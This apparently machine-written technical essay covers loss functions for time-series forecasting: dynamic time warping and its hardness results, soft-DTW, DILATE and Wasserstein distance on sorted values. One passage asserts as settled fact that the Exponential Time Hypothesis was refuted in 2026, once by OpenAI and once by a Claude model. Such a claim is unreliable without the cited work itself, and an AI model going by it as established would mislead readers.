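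Dynamic time warping handles a faulty reading no better than squared error does, because it must match every value in each series to a value in the other. If the meter wrongly records a 4 at step 6, that reading adds 16 even to a perfect forecast's error.

DTW also depends on the scale of the data. Multiplying both series by 10 multiplies the distance by 100, so people often standardise the series first. Subtracting each series' own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation is a mistake when scoring forecasts, because it removes size errors. For example, it makes the half-height pulse identical to the outcome, so the cost falls from 4 to 0. Standardising both series with the mean and standard deviation of past data preserves size errors.

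DTW violates the triangle inequality, as Jain and others have shown, and the pulse example is a simple case. The narrow pulse and the six-hour block of 4s are at distance zero from each other, but their distances from a day with no event are 16 and 96. The violation remains with absolute instead of squared differences, which give distances of 4 and 24. Two forecasts at DTW distance zero from each other can therefore get very different scores against the same outcome.

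### Computing time

The recursion fills H × H cells, so doubling the horizon quadruples the work. The fastest known exact algorithm for arbitrary series of numbers hardly improves on this quadratic growth. According to Jihan Wang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Hardness of Approximating Dynamic Time Warping*, Gold and Sharir reduced the time to the order of H² log log log H / log log H. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, this roughly halves the work at a horizon of 720 and also at a horizon of a million.

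There is some theoretical reason to think that no algorithm will be much faster than quadratic time. Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Quadratic-Time Hardness of LCS and other Sequence Similarity Measures*, and Bringmann and Künnemann (2015), in *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping*, independently proved that an algorithm whose running time grows like H to any power below 2, such as 1.99, would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). This hypothesis holds that, for logical formulas with long enough clauses, no algorithm can decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies the formula much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ settings. Bringmann and Künnemann's proof covers series of plain numbers, the kind that forecasters compare.

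SETH is now known to be false. It implies a weaker hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which a Claude model found.

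The refutation of SETH does not invalidate the lower bounds on DTW's running time, because the 2015 proofs need only a weaker assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. The problem is to find, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, one vector from each list that never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes n² comparisons, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm's running time grows like a power of n below 2. SETH implies this hypothesis but the reverse does not hold, so the hypothesis may still be true.

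Boneh and colleagues give a new version of the proof that shows how DTW can encode such a search. They use strings of letters, where each mismatched pair adds 1 to the distance. A bit x from one vector becomes one or two copies of the letter a (two if x is 1) followed by b, and a bit y from the other becomes one or two copies of b (two if y is 1) followed by a. The DTW distance between the two strings is 3 if both bits are 1 and 2 otherwise. Joining these pieces with long separators gives two strings whose distance is a fixed amount plus the number of positions where both vectors have a 1. They then lay out all the vectors of both lists along two long strings, so that a path with a small total distance exists only if some pair of vectors has no such position. A much faster DTW algorithm would therefore also find such a pair much faster.

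A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would remove the main reason for thinking that DTW cannot be sped up, but it would not itself speed up DTW.

Some kinds of series allow faster exact methods. If the series take only two different values, the time grows in proportion to H. If they contain long runs of repeated values, an algorithm can work with whole runs instead of single values. Both series in the pulse example have three runs, so there are 9 blocks to compute instead of 64 cells. This would help somewhat with the output of a solar panel, which is zero all night, but not with most demand series, whose values rarely repeat exactly. The computation is also faster when the two series are already close. For strings at distance k or less, where each mismatch adds at least 1 to the distance, it takes time proportional to H × k, and Boneh and colleagues prove that this cannot be improved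 much if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds.

Accepting an approximate answer gives only a limited speedup. Jihan Wang describes a method by Kuszmaul that, for some kinds of data, is about ten times faster if the user accepts an answer that may be ten times too large. Under a further hypothesis, Wang proves that no deterministic algorithm whose running time grows as H raised to a power below 2 can guarantee an answer within a constant factor, even for series that contain only the values 0, 1 and 2.

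FastDTW, which Salvador and Chan published in 2007, is popular but offers no such guarantee. It finds a path on shortened copies of the two series, then refines it at full length by searching only nearby cells. Its running time grows in proportion to H, but Wu and Keogh found in 2020 that in realistic uses it is usually slower than exact DTW with a limit on how far the path may stray from the diagonal, because FastDTW does more work per cell.

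### Why the gradient jumps

Researchers often call DTW non-differentiable, which sounds as if it had no gradient at all. In fact it has one almost everywhere. While the cheapest path stays the same, the distance is an ordinary sum of squares, and its slope with respect to forecast value i is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{DTW}}{\partial \hat{y}_i} = 2\sum_{j:\,(i,j)\in\text{path}} (\hat{y}_i - y_j).$$

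For the early ramp, the DTW gradient is (2,0,0,2), while the squared-error gradient is (2,2,2,2). Training on DTW would initially lower only the two end values of the forecast.

Dynamic time warping has no single gradient where two optimal paths tie and their gradients disagree. Suppose a cautious forecaster puts half-height pulses at 17:00 and 19:00, either side of the real peak at 18:00. Pairing the peak with either pulse gives a total squared error of 8. If the 17:00 pulse is slightly taller, the optimal path pairs the peak with it. The gradient is then −4 at 17:00 and +4 at 19:00, so training raises the first pulse and lowers the second. If the 19:00 pulse is slightly taller, both signs flip. An infinitesimal change in the forecast can therefore reverse the direction of training.

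When the forecast is all zeros, eight pairings tie, because the real peak adds 16 to the total whichever zero it pairs with. Automatic differentiation software still returns a gradient for whichever path its tie-breaking rule selects, so a gradient step could start building the peak at any of the eight hours. With squared error, a gradient step raises the forecast only at 18:00.

For training a model, though, I think the jumps matter less than the places where the gradient is zero. The pulses that are one and three steps late both have a DTW distance of zero, so their gradients are zero at every step. Training on DTW alone would therefore not move either pulse. Soft-DTW smooths out the jumps by blending all the paths, and timing penalties such as the temporal distortion index (TDI) address the shifts that DTW does not penalize.

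### Reading delays from the path

Forecasters now often report DTW alongside pointwise errors. The two can rank different models first, as they do for long forecasts of electrical brain activity in *BrainDyn* (Viswanath, Ketonis and colleagues, 2026). The DTW distance alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were on time, but the warping path records which steps were paired. *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta, 2020) uses the path instead of the distance.

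Laperre and colleagues forecast the disturbance storm time (Dst) index, an hourly measure of how far solar storms disturb the Earth's magnetic field. Severe storms can damage satellites and power grids, so a few hours' warning is valuable. They trained a neural network on squared error to predict the next six hours from the previous six hours of solar wind and Dst data. Its root mean squared error was 3.7 nanotesla one hour ahead and 9.6 six hours ahead, compared with 4.7 and 11.9 for a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest observed value. The network was also about as accurate as published models.

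Plots of individual storms looked much worse. The network's five-hour-ahead forecasts showed storms starting five hours late. It had mostly learned to repeat the latest value, which gives a fairly low squared error because the index changes slowly, but is useless as a warning.

To measure this over the whole test period, Laperre and colleagues took all the forecasts made a given number of hours ahead, joined them into one long series, and aligned that series with the observations by DTW. They recorded the difference in hours for every pair on the path and counted how often each difference occurred. They first checked the method on the persistence forecast, whose delay is known in advance. One hour ahead, 99.7% of the pairs showed a delay of one hour. Six hours ahead, 98.1% showed a delay of six hours, and the rest arose because the path's ends are fixed. The DTW distance would not have revealed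 the delay, because a persistence forecast joined this way is a copy of the observations shifted by a few hours, and without a limit on the path its distance would be close to zero.

The network's delays were more spread out but followed the same pattern.

| Hours ahead | Pairs with no delay | Pairs with a delay equal to the hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 35.5% |
| 6 | 7.9% | 39.7% |

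For forecasts made one to six hours ahead, the most common delay equaled the number of hours ahead. The evidence that the forecasts ran late is strong because the plots and the warping path agree. But the method could not have detected early forecasts, because Laperre and colleagues allowed a forecast value to pair only with an observation from the same hour or an earlier one. Six hours was also the longest delay they counted, so the result for six-hour forecasts may include pairs that would have matched better at a longer delay.

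Counting delayed pairs over all hours has another weakness. When the pulse is one step late, every optimal path pairs the two pulses and shows a one-hour delay. The zeros on either side add nothing to the distance whether or not they are paired with a delay, so the share of delayed pairs depends on how the software breaks ties. Real measurements seldom tie exactly, but in quiet periods the pairing depends on small fluctuations. Counting only the hours around each storm would give a cleaner estimate of how late the warnings came.

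Laperre and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the hourly change in the index, which it could not get right by copying the latest value. The pattern of delays largely disappeared. One hour ahead, the network's squared error was about 40% lower than that of a constant forecast of the average. Six hours ahead, it was only 2.5% lower, and the delays on the path were scattered from zero to five hours. They caution that the path means little at that range because the forecast no longer resembles the observations. DTW finds a minimum-distance path between any two series, even unrelated ones.

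## Soft-DTW and DILATE

Soft-DTW removes the jumps in the gradient of dynamic time warping. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum over warping paths with a smoothed minimum,

$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1,\dots,a_n\} = -\gamma \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-a_i/\gamma},$$

where γ, often called the temperature, is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. With γ = 1, the smoothed minimum of 0 and 16 is almost exactly 0, but the smoothed minimum of 0 and 0 is −log 2, or −0.69. The smoothed value is always below the ordinary minimum, and it falls further below when many costs nearly tie. As γ shrinks towards zero, the two become equal.

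Soft-DTW is the smoothed minimum of the costs of all warping paths. The DTW recursion computes it if the smoothed minimum replaces the ordinary one in every cell, so computing time still grows with H².

### An average of paths

Soft-DTW gives each path a weight proportional to e to the power −cost/γ, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Let E(i,j) be the total weight of the paths that pass through cell (i,j). The slope with respect to forecast value i is then

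$$\frac{\partial\, \text{soft-DTW}}{\partial \hat{y}_i} = 2\sum_{j=1}^{H} (\hat{y}_i - y_j)\,E(i,j).$$

The DTW gradient has the same form, with E equal to 1 on the cheapest path and 0 everywhere else. Under soft-DTW, E changes gradually as the forecast changes, so the gradient no longer jumps.

A backward pass through the table gives E. It starts at the last cell, where E = 1 because every path ends there, and works back to the first. Each cell collects a share of the weight of each of its three later neighbours, in proportion to how much it contributed to that neighbour's smoothed minimum. This also takes H² time, but it needs the whole table in memory for every series, whereas computing the DTW distance alone needs only two rows.

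Le Guen and Thome wrote their own backward pass for PyTorch. It was about 20 times faster than PyTorch's automatic differentiation for forecasts of 20 steps and up to 35 times faster for 100 steps.

The all-zero forecast in the pulse example shows the effect of averaging. With DTW, the position of the new peak depends on a tie-breaking rule. With soft-DTW at γ = 1, the gradient over the eight steps is −0.26, −1.01, −1.80, −2.03, −1.61, −0.91, −0.32 and −0.05, so a training update raises the whole forecast into a hump that peaks at step 4, the correct hour.

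### Does soft-DTW notice a delay?

Unlike DTW, soft-DTW gives a late pulse a worse score than a perfect forecast. The last column of this table shows scores from a corrected version of soft-DTW, explained below.

| Forecast | DTW | Soft-DTW, γ = 1 | Soft-DTW divergence, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | −6.71 | 0 |
| One step early | 0 | −6.47 | 0.32 |
| One step late | 0 | −6.44 | 0.27 |
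| Three steps late | 0 | −4.11 | 2.96 |
| Half height, on time | 4 | −2.76 | 4.00 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 4.89 | 13.64 |
| All zeros | 16 | 5.73 | 14.48 |

The scores differ because the forecasts have different numbers of paths with zero total error. Such a path pairs the two pulses with each other and otherwise pairs zeros with zeros. There are 819 of these paths for the perfect forecast, 625 for the pulse one step late and 61 for the pulse three steps late. With γ = 1, soft-DTW is in effect minus the logarithm of that count, so fewer zero-error paths mean a higher score.

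Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2019), in *Spatio-Temporal Alignments*, proved that this increase is at least quadratic in the delay if γ is small enough (at most 1.15 in the pulse example). At γ = 1, a pulse one, two or three steps late scores 0.27, 1.05 or 2.60 more than the perfect forecast, roughly in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. The bound is loose, since it guarantees an increase of only 0.72 for three steps.

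Janati and colleagues tested the effect on 200 simulated brain signals, each peaking at step 5 or 15 of 20 in one of two brain regions. They used a cost that accounts for distances across the brain's surface. Without smoothing, the measure separated the signals only by region, but at γ = 0.1 it separated all four groups.

In forecasting, this sensitivity to time is weaker than the theorem suggests. The increase is proportional to γ, so at γ = 0.01 a delay of three steps adds only 0.026, while halving the height of the pulse adds 4. The theorem also assumes that the series is constant before and after the event, which is true of a solar panel's output at night but not of a town's electricity demand.

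At larger values of γ, the increase stops beyond a certain delay. *Averaging Spatio-temporal Signals using Optimal Transport and Soft Alignments* (Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort, 2022) shows this for series with a single pulse. Beyond that delay, so few free paths remain that the many paths that fail to match the pulses dominate the sum. The paper uses this result to derive a formula that gives a suitable γ for the longest delay the user wants the score to register.

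A higher soft-DTW score does not guarantee a useful gradient for training. For the pulse one step late, the largest entry of the gradient at γ = 1 is about 0.0000025, against 8 for squared error. Nearly all the weight lies on paths that pair equal values, and slightly changing one hour's forecast does not move the pulse to another hour. Training on soft-DTW would therefore leave the pulse where it is, even though the late pulse scores worse than the perfect one.

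Early and late pulses get slightly different scores because step 4 is not in the middle of the horizon, not because the measure favors one direction.

### Too much smoothing

DTW distances grow with the square of the data's scale, so γ has to grow with them. In the pulse example, at γ = 16, which equals the squared height of the pulse, soft-DTW is −140.6 for the perfect forecast, −150.5 for the half-height pulse and −151.1 for the all-zero forecast. Lower is better, so a model trained on this loss would learn to predict no event.

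As γ grows further, the weights of all 48,639 paths become equal. The forecast with the lowest score is then a low hump, (0.11, 0.46, 0.87, 1.03, 0.85, 0.48, 0.17, 0.03), with the same total as the real pulse, 4 units, but about a quarter of its height. Heavy smoothing thus brings back the blurred forecast that DTW was meant to avoid.

A very small γ has the opposite problem, since the loss again behaves like DTW. When Cuturi and Blondel averaged a set of heartbeat recordings with γ = 0.01 and a random starting point, the optimisation stopped in a poor local minimum, and the average had a kink that none of the recordings had. With γ = 1 the average matched the recordings well. Some smoothing helps even when the goal is to minimise DTW itself. On 97% of 79 datasets, minimising soft-DTW with γ = 0.001 reached a lower DTW value than minimising DTW directly.

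They also ran what they called a preliminary forecasting test. On datasets from the same public archive, they trained a small neural network to predict the last 40% of each series from the first 60%. The training loss was either squared error or soft-DTW with one of four values of γ, and they ranked the five versions on each dataset. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best, for networks with random starting values.

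| Trained on | Rank when scored on DTW | Rank when scored on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.46 | 1.05 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 1 | 3.55 | 2.41 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.42 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.01 | 2.79 | 4.13 |
| Soft-DTW, γ = 0.001 | 1.87 | 3.99 |

Each kind of loss does best on its own measure, though at γ = 1 soft-DTW was no better than squared error on DTW. At γ = 0.001, soft-DTW clearly did best on DTW but ranked near the bottom on squared error. Starting the soft-DTW network from the network already trained on squared error improved its average rank on DTW further, to 1.29.

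### The corrected divergence

In the tables above, a perfect forecast does not score zero. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, showed that soft-DTW can be negative and, more seriously, that with squared differences its minimum is never at the true series, whatever γ is. At γ = 1 this hardly matters for the tall, isolated pulse, where the best height differs from 4 by about a millionth. It matters when the series has features whose squared size is comparable to γ, because soft-DTW then gives a lower score to a forecast with those features smoothed away. Blondel and colleagues note that this can be useful for removing noise. *Soft-MSM* (2026), which proposes another smoothed alignment loss, repeats the criticism that a score with these properties is hard to interpret as a dissimilarity.

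Blondel and colleagues correct the score by subtracting what each series scores against itself:

$$D_\gamma(\hat{y}, y) = \text{soft-DTW}_\gamma(\hat{y}, y) - \tfrac12\,\text{soft-DTW}_\gamma(\hat{y}, \hat{y}) - \tfrac12\,\text{soft-DTW}_\gamma(y, y).$$

Under the soft-DTW divergence, a perfect forecast scores exactly zero. In the pulse example at γ = 16, where the row of zeros scored better under plain soft-DTW, its divergence is 5.6. The divergence takes more computation than plain soft-DTW because the forecast and the outcome each need a table of their own.

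Blondel and colleagues proved that the divergence is never negative, and is zero only for identical series, if the cost is the absolute difference or a modified form of the squared difference. For ordinary squared differences, they proved only that the gradient is zero at the true series, and conjectured from numerical evidence that the other two properties also hold.

The correction helped in classification. On 87% of 84 datasets, a nearest-neighbour classifier was at least 99% as accurate with the divergence as with plain soft-DTW. Plain soft-DTW was at least 99% as accurate as the divergence on 53%. For forecasting, Le Guen and Thome (2021), in *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria*, found that using a normalised soft-DTW as a training loss added computation without improving results. One likely reason is that they used small values of γ. At γ = 0.01, smoothing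 changes the scores in the pulse example by at most 0.11, so there is little to correct.

### DILATE: a separate charge for timing

Soft-DTW still tolerates almost any delay when γ is small. DILATE, the loss that Le Guen and Thome introduced in 2019, adds an explicit charge for timing:

$$\text{DILATE} = \alpha \times \text{soft-DTW} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{smoothed TDI}.$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The temporal distortion index (TDI) comes from earlier work on wind and solar forecasts, and it measures how far the DTW path strays from the diagonal, where each forecast step is paired with the outcome at the same time. Le Guen and Thome define it with a penalty matrix Ω, which has an entry for every cell of the table. TDI is the sum of the entries along the best path. In their experiments,

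$$\Omega(h,j) = \frac{(h-j)^2}{H^2},$$

where h is the forecast step and j the outcome step.

For the pulse one step late, the path has to pair forecast step 5 with outcome step 4. It can follow the diagonal to (3,3), move to (4,3), (5,4) and (6,5), and return to the diagonal at (6,6). Three cells are one step off the diagonal, so the TDI is 3/64, or 0.047. The early pulse has the same TDI. For the pulse three steps late, the path must pass through (6,3), (7,4) and (8,5), which contribute 9 each, and the cells before and after them add 10. The TDI is 37/64, or 0.578. Unlike squared error and DTW, the TDI penalizes a longer delay more heavily.

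The matrix can also penalize early and late forecasts differently, because late pairings lie below the diagonal (h greater than j) and early ones above it. If a flood basin operator doubles every entry below the diagonal, a pulse forecast one step late has a TDI of 6/64, while one forecast a step early stays at 3/64. A battery owner could double the entries above the diagonal instead. Le Guen and Thome point out that asymmetric penalties are possible, but they use the symmetric matrix in their experiments.

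#### Ties

These values assume that the path strays from the diagonal no more than necessary, which DTW does not require. In the pulse example, when the forecast pulse is one step late, 625 paths tie as optimal, and their TDI ranges from 3/64 to 39/64. For the perfect forecast, the TDI of the optimal paths ranges from 0 to 25/64. A perfect forecast can therefore have a higher TDI than a late one, depending on how the software breaks ties.

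Le Guen and Thome smoothed TDI for a different reason. The best path can change abruptly as the forecast changes, so a TDI calculated from it has no usable gradient. They replaced the best path with the weighted average of all paths, which is the matrix E from the soft-DTW gradient. The smoothed TDI is the sum of E(h,j) × Ω(h,j) over the table. Its gradient requires second derivatives of soft-DTW, which another pass computes in O(H²) time.

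Averaging also breaks the ties, but not in favour of the perfect forecast. The table uses γ = 0.01, the value from their experiments, and α = 0.5.

| Forecast | TDI, least distorted path | Smoothed TDI | DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.103 | 0.018 |
| One step early | 0.047 | 0.186 | 0.061 |
| One step late | 0.047 | 0.173 | 0.054 |
| Three steps late | 0.578 | 0.799 | 0.379 |
| Half height, on time | 0 | 0.103 | 2.018 |
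| Flat 0.5 | 0 | 0.000 | 7.000 |
| All zeros | 0 | 0.370 | 8.133 |

The flat forecast has a perfect timing score, better than that of the perfect forecast. Every step off the diagonal would add to its DTW cost, so its best path is the diagonal. In the ramp example, the reversed ramp also has a path along the diagonal, with a TDI of 0, while the early ramp has a TDI of 3/16. The timing term doesn't measure whether the forecast resembles the outcome, so it cannot be used alone. Le Guen and Thome saw the same problem in training, where both the squared error and the shape error rose sharply as they lowered α towards 0.

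With both terms, DILATE ranks the forecasts sensibly. The pulses one step off score slightly worse than the perfect forecast, the pulse three steps late scores clearly worse, and the forecasts with no event score worst.

However, this ranking depends on the units, because the soft-DTW term grows with the square of the data while TDI has no units. Dividing all values by 4, so that the real pulse has height 1, reduces the DILATE of the half-height pulse to 0.143 but leaves that of the pulse three steps late at 0.379, which reverses their order. Users of DILATE therefore have to choose α again for each dataset or standardise the data first.

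#### Where the timing term helps

The timing term's gradient is also practically zero for all the displaced full pulses, because a small change in any one hour's forecast leaves the pulse where it is and the paths keep their weights. The timing term does help when the forecast has no clear peak yet. For the row of zeros at γ = 0.01, its gradient is about −16, −40 and −20 at steps 3, 4 and 5, and positive at the other five steps, so a training step raises the forecast around the right hour and lowers it elsewhere. The soft-DTW term alone has a gradient of only −2 at step 4 and raises all eight steps. On this small example, DILATE can influence where a peak forms but cannot move one that has already formed in the wrong place. Real series are noisy and a network's outputs change together, so training may still move a misplaced peak, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

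### The 2019 experiments

Le Guen and Thome compared three training losses: MSE, soft-DTW and DILATE. They used three datasets with sudden changes:

- The synthetic series have 40 steps. The first 20 contain two peaks, and the last 20 contain a single step up or down. The heights of the peaks determine the size of the step, and their spacing determines its time, apart from a random offset of up to three steps. There were 500 series each for training, validation and testing.
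- ECG5000 contains 5,000 heartbeat recordings of 140 steps. The models saw the first 84 and predicted the last 56.
- The traffic data give the hourly occupancy of a Californian road. The models saw one week and predicted the next 24 hours.

Le Guen and Thome trained a fully connected network with one layer of 128 units and a recurrent network of the same size, which reads the series step by step. They averaged each result over ten runs. They set γ to 0.01 and chose α on validation data so that DILATE would match soft-DTW on shape. The chosen α was 0.5 for the synthetic and heartbeat data and 0.8 for traffic.

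The table shows the results for the recurrent network. The paper rescales each score for readability, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Dataset | Scored on | Trained on MSE | Trained on soft-DTW | Trained on DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | MSE | 1.10 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| | DTW | 24.6 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| | TDI | 17.2 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| ECG5000 | MSE | 21.2 | 75.1 | 30.3 |
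| | DTW | 17.8 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| | TDI | 8.27 | 27.2 | 6.59 |
| Traffic | MSE | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| | DTW | 24.6 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| | TDI | 15.4 | 22.3 | 14.4 |

Training with Soft-DTW alone slightly improved the shape of the forecasts but made their timing much worse. On the heartbeat data, its squared error was more than three times that of the model trained with MSE. DILATE kept most or all of the improvement in shape and had the best timing on every dataset.

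Results for the fully connected network were similar except on the traffic data, where training on DILATE tripled the squared error, from 0.62 to 1.93, while DTW improved only from 24.6 to 23.1 and TDI hardly changed. Across all six combinations of network and dataset, training on DILATE gave lower DTW and TDI than training on MSE, but the difference was statistically significant in five cases for DTW and only three for TDI. Squared error did not differ significantly in three cases and was lower with MSE training in the other three.

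A model trained on smoothed DTW and TDI should do well on DTW and TDI, so Le Guen and Thome added two scores that no model had trained on. The ramp score compares how steeply the two series rise and fall. The Hausdorff distance is the largest time gap between an abrupt change in one series and the nearest abrupt change in the other. On the synthetic data, the average Hausdorff distance was 2.70 steps with DILATE, 2.87 with MSE and 3.45 with soft-DTW. The ramp scores, in the same order, were 4.99, 5.80 and 4.27. DILATE did better than MSE on both scores, but its advantage in timing was less than a fifth of a step. On the heartbeat and traffic data, the differences in timing between DILATE and MSE were smaller than the variation between runs.

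Le Guen and Thome also tried adding the timing penalty to the DTW alignment itself, so that it avoids long shifts. On the synthetic data, two versions of this had worse TDI scores than DILATE (17.8 and 19.6, compared with 14.8) and about the same shape scores. They attribute the difference to DILATE's separation of the two terms. DILATE aligns matching events without a timing penalty, and the timing term then measures how far apart they are.

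### Later tests and objections

The 2019 networks were small, but in their 2021 paper Le Guen and Thome trained two stronger models, N-Beats and Informer, with and without DILATE. On the synthetic data, DILATE lowered Informer's DTW from 20.1 to 18.5 and its TDI from 13.1 to 11.6, but slightly raised N-Beats' TDI. On electricity demand data, N-Beats gained little from DILATE, with DTW falling from 15.6 to 15.5 and TDI from 4.6 to 4.4. The benefit seems to be largest when the series has abrupt changes that the model would otherwise blur.

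Chen, Obrecht and Kuznik (2024) compared losses for short-term forecasts of household electricity demand, which is spiky. They checked whether each model predicted the peaks at all, and measured errors in the peaks' timing and height. Soft-DTW captured peaks better than the other common losses, including MSE and mean absolute error. Combining soft-DTW with MSE, mean absolute error or TDI also improved the peak forecasts, but the three combinations differed little. If that holds more widely, forecasters may not need TDI, the more complicated timing term, because squared error also penalizes mistimed peaks.

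TILDE-Q, which proposes a later loss that compares shapes without aligning the series, raises a different objection. Noise can send the DTW path off course, and the timing term then penalizes the forecast for a delay that does not exist. In the pulse example, suppose the forecast pulse is exactly on time, but the outcome has a ripple of height 0.1 at step 6 and the forecast has one at step 7. DTW pairs the two ripples because that lowers the summed squared error by 0.02. The path now leaves the diagonal at three cells, so the TDI is 3/64, the same as when the real peak arrives an hour late. TDI measures how far the path strays, regardless of the size of the feature that caused it. Smoothing weakens the effect if γ is well above the squared size of the noise, but a γ that large also blurs real features of the same size.

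*Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats shape alignment as one of four families of loss function for neural forecasters, alongside likelihood estimation, distribution balancing and conditional generation, in which the model generates the future series much as an image generator produces a picture. Pointwise losses treat each future step separately even though neighbouring values depend on each other, and all four families address this weakness. Alignment does so by matching the steps that belong together, which is why it needs a table of H × H cells. Wasserstein distances avoid the table, at least for a single series, by sorting the values or moving them along the time axis.

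## Wasserstein distance on sorted values

The Wasserstein distance between two piles of sand is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where moving a grain takes more work the farther it travels. Mathematicians call the study of such problems optimal transport. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes it as comparing objects by asking how mass should move.

To compare two series this way, drop the time labels and put one grain on a number line for each value. The outcome in the pulse example becomes seven grains at 0 and one at 4, and so does the forecast one step late. The line measures demand, not time, so the grain at 4 stands for one hour with a demand of 4, whichever hour it was. Moving a grain from a to b costs (a − b)². The smallest total cost, divided by the number of grains, is the squared Wasserstein distance, W2², and the 2 in W2 refers to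 the squaring. (The Wasserstein distance along the time axis is a separate measure, which moves the demand itself from hour to hour.)

### The cheapest pairing

There are 40,320 ways to pair eight grains with eight destinations. Kamenetsky (2026), in *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching*, shows that splitting grains between destinations never beats the best one-to-one pairing, and that on a line there is no need to search for it. The cheapest pairing matches the smallest forecast value with the smallest outcome value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on:

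$$H \times W_2^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\hat{y}_{(h)} - y_{(h)}\right)^2,$$

where the subscript (h) marks the h-th smallest value of each series.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let a ≤ b be two forecast values and c ≤ d two outcome values, and suppose that a pairing crosses them, matching a with d and b with c. Uncrossing them saves

$$(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2 - (a-c)^2 - (b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c),$$

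which is never negative. Uncrossing one pair after another turns any pairing into the sorted one, and no step raises the cost. Kamenetsky proves the same for any convex function of the difference, including the absolute difference.

W2² never exceeds MSE. MSE is the mean squared difference when each forecast value is paired with the outcome at the same hour. Pairing the values in sorted order gives W2², which is the smallest mean squared difference of any pairing.

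Sorting takes time proportional to H log H. For a horizon of 720, that is roughly 6,800 basic steps, compared with 518,400 cells for dynamic time warping. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) reports that solving a general transport problem takes time on the order of n³ log n, so the one-dimensional case is much faster. On Kamenetsky's small test machine, exact matching took 11.5 seconds for 8,000 points in the plane and 0.11 seconds for a million points on a line. The two series can also differ in length. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a method that takes n + m further operations once series of n and m values are sorted, so a forecaster could score an hourly forecast against quarter-hourly readings.

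### Scores on the two examples

The table gives plain sums, as before, so the last column is H × W2².

| Forecast | Summed squared error | DTW | Sorted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One step early | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps late | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All zeros | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ramp, one step early | 4 | 2 | 4 |
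| Ramp, reversed | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The pulses get the same scores as under DTW. The calculation ignores the hour at which each value occurs, which removes the double penalty but also means that a pulse three hours early or late scores the same as one on time.

Wasserstein distance on sorted values wrongly ranks the reversed ramp above the early one. The reversed ramp contains the same values as the true series, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it gets a perfect score even though it forecasts a fall instead of a climb. The early ramp and the true series are both already in ascending order, so sorting changes neither, and each value is still off by 1. Sorting removes the penalty for a shift only if the same values stay inside the window, and moving the ramp one step earlier replaces the 0 with a 4.

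DTW treats the early ramp mostly as a timing error, while comparing sorted values treats it as a level error. Over a climb of 100 steps, the DTW distance is still 2 but the distance between sorted values is 100, which is fairer for a supplier whose forecast was 1 too high every hour.

The sorted distance also measures other size errors more consistently than DTW. Adding 1 to every value of a pulse forecast adds 8 to the sorted distance wherever the pulse is, while under DTW the increase grew with the delay. The six-hour block of 4s, which DTW scored the same as the one-hour pulse, has a sorted distance of 80 because five of its 4s are paired with zeros. A pulse at step 8 has a sorted distance of 0, like the other misplaced pulses, but its DTW distance was 32 because it touches the edge of the horizon.

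The unsquared distance is the Euclidean distance between the two sorted series, divided by √H, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which DTW violates. However, it is also zero between different orderings of the same values, and a day of 24 different hourly values has 24! (about 6 × 10²³) orderings. A forecaster who used yesterday's demand as the forecast would therefore get the same score after shuffling the hours at random.

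### The part of squared error that comes from order

Sorting changes neither the sum of the squared forecast values nor the sum of the squared outcomes. The only thing that changes is the overlap between the two series, so

$$\mathrm{MSE} - W_2^2 = 2\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat{y}_{(h)}\,y_{(h)} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{y}_t\,y_t\right).$$

The gap between MSE and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is twice the difference between the mean product of the sorted values and the mean product of the values in time order. For the pulse one step late, the first mean is 16/8 = 2 and the second is 0, so the gap is 4, which equals its MSE. The gap is zero when no pair of hours has the forecast higher in one hour and the outcome higher in the other. The half-height pulse and the early ramp both meet this condition, as does any flat line, because its values are all equal.

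Hydrologists use the same split to diagnose models of river flow. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, argue for breaking MSE into interpretable parts instead of inventing new composite scores, and they demonstrate several breakdowns on three models at 1,021 river gauges across the United States. HyTEST's *D-Score Suite (v1) Benchmark* provides code for a breakdown into three parts. The bias is the square of the average error, the distribution error is the variance of the differences between the two sorted series, and the sequence error is the remainder. The bias and distribution error add up to W2², so the sequence error is the gap above.

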